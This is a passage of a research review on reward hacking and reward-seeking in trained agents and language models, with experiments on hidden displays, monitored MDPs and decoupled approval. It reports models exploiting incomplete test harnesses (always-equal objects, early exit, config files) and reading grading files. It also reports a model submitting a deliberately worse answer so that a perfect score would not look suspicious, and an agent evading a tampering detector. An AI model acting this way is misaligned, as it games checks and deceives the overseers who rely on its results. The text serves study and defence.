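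The evaluator that set the reward was incomplete, and a program could exploit it in three ways. It could return an object that compares equal to everything, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A complete set of tests measured whether the program worked, but didn't affect the reward. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete evaluator and less than 0.1 on the complete tests.

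At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed collection of solutions and asked three questions about each: whether it was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers. The abilities appeared in this order:

| What the model did | Training step at which it became common |
|---|---|
| Judged whether a solution was correct | 27 |
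| Predicted whether the evaluator would accept it | 47 |
| Explained how a wrong solution could pass | 103 |
| Hacked in at least a quarter of its own solutions | 164 |

The answers also helped to predict later hacking. Beigi and colleagues looked at checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time. 20 steps later, those with the lowest scores on the questions hacked 5% of the time, while those with the highest scores hacked 37% of the time.

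The model hacked occasionally before it learned to predict the evaluator, and regularly only afterward. In a published series of answers to one sorting problem, it was already submitting the object that equals everything at step 40, but its reasoning treated this as a valid solution. By step 80 its reasoning was uncertain, and by step 140 it wrote that the program didn't sort anything but that the tests would accept it. Probably, a few early hacks succeeded without much understanding, and training strengthened both the hacks and the reasoning that went with them.

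The question about the evaluator also contained a hint, since it mentioned a limited evaluator "such as an incomplete test harness". A good answer shows that the model can predict such an evaluator when asked, but not that it does so while writing code. To test whether it does, Beigi and colleagues identified patterns in the model's activations that correlated with high scores on the three questions, then removed them while the model worked. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The model also wrote fewer solutions that satisfied the evaluator while solving only part of the problem, and more that failed outright. The patterns therefore seem to contribute to writing code to suit the evaluator.

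The researchers then changed the evaluator at step 180 without telling the model. When they blocked two of the three exploits, hacking shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks. Because the model was still training, rewards could have caused this shift by strengthening the exploit that still worked and weakening the others, even if the model never noticed the change.

In another branch, the complete tests set the reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model kept the knowledge of the evaluator that it had stopped using. Its scores on the three questions stayed almost the same, and when the incomplete evaluator returned after 80 steps, hacking became common again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

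The three exploits worked throughout the original training, so the model could learn them in its weights without a display. A display naming the exploits might have sped up learning, but Beigi and colleagues didn't train a model with one.

### Whether a visible signal is necessary

An agent can base its behaviour on a grader without seeing a signal from it. Højmark and colleagues' models changed their coding style according to what they had learned about a grader, even on tasks whose prompts contained no information about one. This is the strongest evidence that beliefs about a grader can influence behaviour as a visible signal can, because the two copies of the model differed only in their training documents.

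An agent might still need to see a signal earlier, when it first learns to care what graders reward. The o3 checkpoints can't show whether this is true, because o3 may have seen test results or scores during training. But Beigi and colleagues' model learned to predict and exploit an evaluator that it never saw. The evidence that its beliefs drove its behaviour is weaker, because the researchers changed the evaluator and continued training instead of changing only the model's beliefs. Even so, the two studies together make it unlikely that reward-seeking always requires a visible signal.

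An agent that already cares about its grader may look for information about it. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints searched for or opened grading files, in up to a third of runs on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

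An agent still needs a visible signal when it has no other way to find out what will earn reward in a particular episode, as with the four shortcuts and perhaps in MoneyWorld. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Beigi and colleagues trained the same model with and without a visible signal. So their results show that reward-seeking can occur without a visible signal, but not whether a visible signal makes it more likely.

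## Hiding the signal, and testing what an agent pursues

The cleaning robot with a running total on its bin could have learned any of three aims. Suppose the training program keeps the count that sets the reward, and the display on the bin only copies it. A floor-directed robot acts to get the floor clean, and uses the displayed total to check that rubbish landed in the bin. A display-directed robot acts to raise the number on the bin, and a count-directed robot acts to raise the number in the program. All three pick up rubbish while the display works and the bin stays locked, so researchers have to create situations in which they would act differently.

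### Four tests on a trained agent

The simplest test is to remove the display. The floor-directed robot keeps cleaning, though it may overlook pieces that bounced off the rim. The display-directed robot has no number to follow, so it may fall back on habit or look for the display. The count-directed robot keeps doing whatever it has learned the program counts. Worse performance is therefore hard to interpret, because the robot may have lost useful information, lost its goal, or been confused by the blank panel. Researchers also have to make sure the signal is gone. Højmark and colleagues show a model adding irrelevant text-processing code to its answer because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for it.

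In the second test, researchers rewrite the display and leave the true reward alone. Suppose the number now rises when the robot drops rubbish on the floor. The floor-directed robot has no reason to litter, but the display-directed robot does. The count-directed robot litters only if it believes that the display still matches the count. If nothing in its input reveals the mismatch, it acts like the display-directed robot, so researchers should repeat the test after telling the robot that the display is broken. The MoneyWorld models followed a rewritten display, which is compatible with pursuing either the display or the count.

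In the third test, the display conflicts with the stated task. The owner asks the robot to leave some confetti on the floor, although picking it up would raise both numbers. Only the floor-directed robot should leave it there, provided the count-directed robot expects picking up confetti to raise the count.

Language models may recognise such a conflict as a test. In examples hand-picked by Højmark and colleagues, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another took the stated grader preference for a trap. A model that sides with users to please a grader passes the test even though it is seeking reward. A model seeking reward may also avoid the highest score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would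 look suspicious if anyone checks".

The fourth test makes the agent give up reward to see the signal or change it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that observe their reward only if they accept a penalty. With the four shortcuts, the display was worth 8 points per episode, so a reward-maximising agent should accept a penalty of up to 8 points to see it. If the same shortcut were always the right one, the agent should stop accepting the penalty once it had learned which. If the descriptions already revealed the payoffs, it should never accept one. An agent that keeps accepting a penalty to see a redundant display is giving up reward to look at it. Accepting slightly too large a penalty is only weak evidence of this, however, because the exact value of reward information is intractable to compute even for simple slot-machine problems.

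If an agent uses time or resources to see a useful signal, we don't learn much about its aim, since information helps with any aim. We learn more if it uses them to change the signal. Suppose the robot can spend time pressing either of two switches, one that adds ten only to the display and one that adds ten only to the program's count.

| Test | Uses the display for the task | Pursues the display | Pursues the reward behind it |
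|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the display | Keeps doing the task, perhaps less well | Falls back on habit or looks for the display | Keeps doing what it believes earns reward |
| Rewrite the display, with the reward fixed | May be misled, but doesn't try to raise the number | Follows the new number | Follows it only while it believes the number matches the reward |
| Set the display against the task | Does the task | Raises the number | Raises the number if it expects reward for doing so |
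| Charge for seeing the display | Pays if this helps with the task | Pays if this helps to raise the number, and perhaps just to see it | Pays if this helps to earn reward |
| Offer a switch for the display alone | Declines | Presses it | Declines |
| Offer a switch for the reward record alone | Declines | Declines | Presses it |

Each robot gives a different combination of results on the two switches, provided it understands what they do. A robot that presses neither may not have learned how. In their work on hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent can fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. They therefore used environments simple enough that they could expect an agent to pursue any incentive revealed to it. Another check is to reward a copy of the robot for pressing a switch and see whether it learns to press it.

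### The missing training experiment

These tests measure what a finished agent pursues. To find out whether seeing the signal taught it that aim, researchers would have to train agents in four conditions. With the four shortcuts, where honesty earns 4 and the right shortcut earns 12, the conditions would be these:

| | Only the display could reveal the right shortcut | The task description also reveals it |
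|---|---|---|
| Display visible | The agent can earn 12, but only by reading the display | The agent can earn 12 by reading either one |
| Display hidden | The agent does best by being honest, for 4 | The agent can earn 12 by reading the description |

The display is decisive in the left column and redundant in the right one. All agents would have the same tasks, reward, network, training length and starting weights, and a blank panel would replace the display when it is hidden. After training, every agent would take the same test on new tasks where a visible display points to an action that the instructions forbid and there is no other mention of reward.

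In the left column, agents with the display are rewarded for taking shortcuts during training, while those without it learn to be honest, so a difference in the final test could come from that practice rather than from what the agents see. In the right column, both groups can earn 12 from shortcuts, so a difference would be better evidence that visibility itself matters. If agents follow the display only after training in which it was decisive, it is more likely because following it was rewarded.

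Testing two finished agents could not settle this, however many tests were run, because each training run produces only one policy. The policy's starting weights and the order of its training tasks are partly random, and they can determine which of the two aims it learns when the reward favours neither. Thousands of test episodes measure one policy precisely, but they don't show what repeating the training would produce.

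Suppose researchers train $m$ agents in one condition and test each for $n$ episodes. The variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{mn},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between agents and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2$ the variance between episodes of the same agent. More episodes shrink only the second term. For example, suppose half of all runs produce an agent that follows the display 90% of the time, and the other half produce one that follows it 10% of the time. Two runs with 5,000 test episodes each give a standard error of 28 percentage points, and half the time both agents turn out the same way. Twenty runs with 500 episodes each cut the error to 9 points with the same total amount of testing. Anyone who treated the 10,000 episodes as independent would report an error of half a point.

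If every run starts from the same pretrained language model, even twenty runs show only what the training does to that model.

### Learning when some rewards are missing

The training algorithm still receives the reward when a display is hidden, but a *monitored Markov decision process* withholds some rewards from the algorithm too. At each step, the agent acts in its environment and can also act on a monitor. The environment produces a reward, and the monitor either passes it on or returns a blank. The agent still aims to maximise all the rewards, including those it never observes, minus any penalty for monitoring. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives examples in which rewards become observable when the agent presses a button, carries a special item or enters an area with sensors.

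Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water eight plants in a small room. Watering a dry plant earns 1 point, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. The robot learns in three steps, which run side by side:

1. It records the rewards that the monitor passes on.
2. It trains a reward model on those records to predict the reward for any situation and action.
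3. It learns which actions to take from the model's predictions, including where the real reward is missing.

In one version, the robot could use a monitor to see its reward, but lost 0.2 points for each step the monitor was on. It learned a nearly optimal policy and soon stopped using the monitor. A robot whose training treated missing rewards as zero kept the monitor on continuously. Under that training, watering a dry plant counted for 0.8 points with the monitor on and nothing with it off, which explains why the robot used the monitor while watering, but not why it used it the rest of the time. A robot that discarded the steps with missing rewards used the monitor only when watering. In a test that deducts points for seeing a signal, constant observation can therefore result from how training handles missing data, without any attachment to the signal.

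In another version, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. In theory this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out the possibility that watering is harmful on the right. The robot with the reward model still watered plants about equally well on both sides, and its predictions were about as accurate on the right as on the left. It correctly assumed that plants on both sides needed water, but it had no way to check.

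The same assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half. The robot lost a point for watering a cactus but never observed the loss, and it watered cacti about as often as plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also report that its prediction error was about two billion times larger in the unmonitored half. The watering is better evidence of the failure, because that ratio isn't meaningful. It comes from dividing by an error close to zero, and its stated uncertainty is about 33,000 times larger than the ratio itself.

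They then let the robot observe what happened when it watered cacti, and put unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. Three on-off inputs encoded each type, with ordinary plants as 110 and cacti as 011. The robot watered the unfamiliar type 100 about 4 times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the monitored side. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that type 100 looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The 95% interval, calculated by resampling 30 training runs, was 0.8 to 8.0 waterings, so the runs probably varied widely.

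To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starts. The models mostly agreed about familiar plants and disagreed about unfamiliar ones. The most cautious policy repeatedly sampled ten models and used the lowest of their predictions. It watered type 100 0.75 times per episode and still watered the ordinary plants. A policy that averaged the ten predictions instead cut the figure to 1.23, so most of the improvement came from using many models, and the rest came from taking the lowest prediction.

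### Rating an action that the agent did not take

Hiding the feedback doesn't solve the problem of an agent that can corrupt it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) leave the agent able to corrupt the feedback but change which action gets the credit.

Their method replaces reward with *approval*, a rating of how good an action is in the current situation, with its long-term effects taken into account. Each training step then works like this:

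1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$.
3. The rating of $k$ comes back, possibly corrupted by what $a$ did.
4. Training uses the rating to make $k$ more or less likely, and gives no credit to $a$.

Suppose a supervisor rates the robot 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing a button, but the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the robot presses it with probability $p$ and training credits the action taken, pressing appears to earn 10 and cleaning earns 1. The gradient for pressing is $9p(1-p)$, so the robot learns to press more often. With decoupled approval, a rating of cleaning is just as likely to receive the extra 10 points as a rating of pressing. The average ratings are then $1 + 10p$ for cleaning and $10p$ for pressing. Because cleaning's average is always 1 higher, the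 gradient for pressing is $-p(1-p)$ and the robot learns to press less often.

The general proof takes one line. If $\delta(k)$ is the honest rating and $c(a)$ the corruption, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c(a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\big].$$

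The last factor is zero because the actions' probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in some is cancelled by decreases in others. The corruption can still make individual updates noisier.

The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. Pressing then gets an average rating of $10p$, compared with 1 for cleaning, so training strengthens pressing once $p$ exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect that the method still works if the agent rarely takes them, as it does here when $p$ is below 10%.

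They tested it in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks in the room, and the agent could push or throw these blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
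| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector penalised tampering and ended the episode when it was fairly sure that tampering had occurred. It worked on agents trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time. Decoupled approval with policy gradient reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards, whose tampering was presumably accidental.

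Most of the drop had already happened with ordinary approval. Those agents maximise the rating of each action separately, so they gain nothing by preparing to tamper later. They threw the blocks when they came across them and then went back to collecting apples. *MONA* (2025) studies a case where preparation matters. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box and earn another point, which covers the penalty for up to a hundred extra steps. If training gives the blocking move no credit for later points, the agent has no incentive to make it. Decoupling is needed when a single action both corrupts the feedback and collects the benefit.

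The approval ratings came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the approval agents had better guidance as well as a different incentive. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval doesn't have this problem. It used 5,000 test episodes but only two training runs per method, although tampering differed by less than 3 points between the two. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Human supervisors would also find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they would have to imagine the results of an action that never happened.

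### The costs of withholding feedback

An agent that can't see whether its work succeeded can't correct it in the same episode, which is why hiding the tests made coding agents worse at honest tasks. If the training algorithm doesn't get the feedback either, mistakes can last indefinitely, as they did when the robot watered cacti. Occasional monitoring helps if it covers every kind of situation. If a random 1% of cactus waterings were monitored, the robot would observe its first penalty after a hundred waterings on average.

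Hiding the reward can also hinder exploration. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but observes a coin's value only after pressing a button, and is penalized for monitoring. Agents are commonly encouraged to explore by having them assume that anything unknown is as good as possible. Under that assumption, both coins look equally valuable, so the agent takes the nearer one, learns nothing about its value and does the same next time. To find the best policy, it first has to press the button, even though doing so seems wasteful.

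Language models face a milder version of this, since the training algorithm receives every reward but the model has to discover by trial and error what earns it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, say that such training leaves a model "blind to the overall reward patterns", and propose describing the reward to it in words. The description could speed up learning, but it would also be a visible signal that the model could learn to follow instead of doing the task.

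Hiding a signal from a trained agent may change its behaviour without removing its habit of following the signal, as with Che and Wu's models. Hiding the signal throughout training avoids teaching the habit, but it doesn't teach the agent to ignore a display that somebody adds later.

Showing the agent a worthless display might protect it better than hiding the display. If the display names one of the four shortcuts at random, following it earns less reward than acting honestly, so training weakens the habit of following it, which hiding the display would not do. The agent would need to see many kinds of worthless display. Otherwise it might learn to ignore only one kind.

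This training would not change an agent that pursues the reward behind the display, because ignoring a random display is also the best way to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about training against reward-seeking in general. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward, so training can't penalise it and may only update its beliefs about what each setting rewards. A count-directed robot trained this way would ignore any display it knew to be random and follow the next one it believed matched the count.
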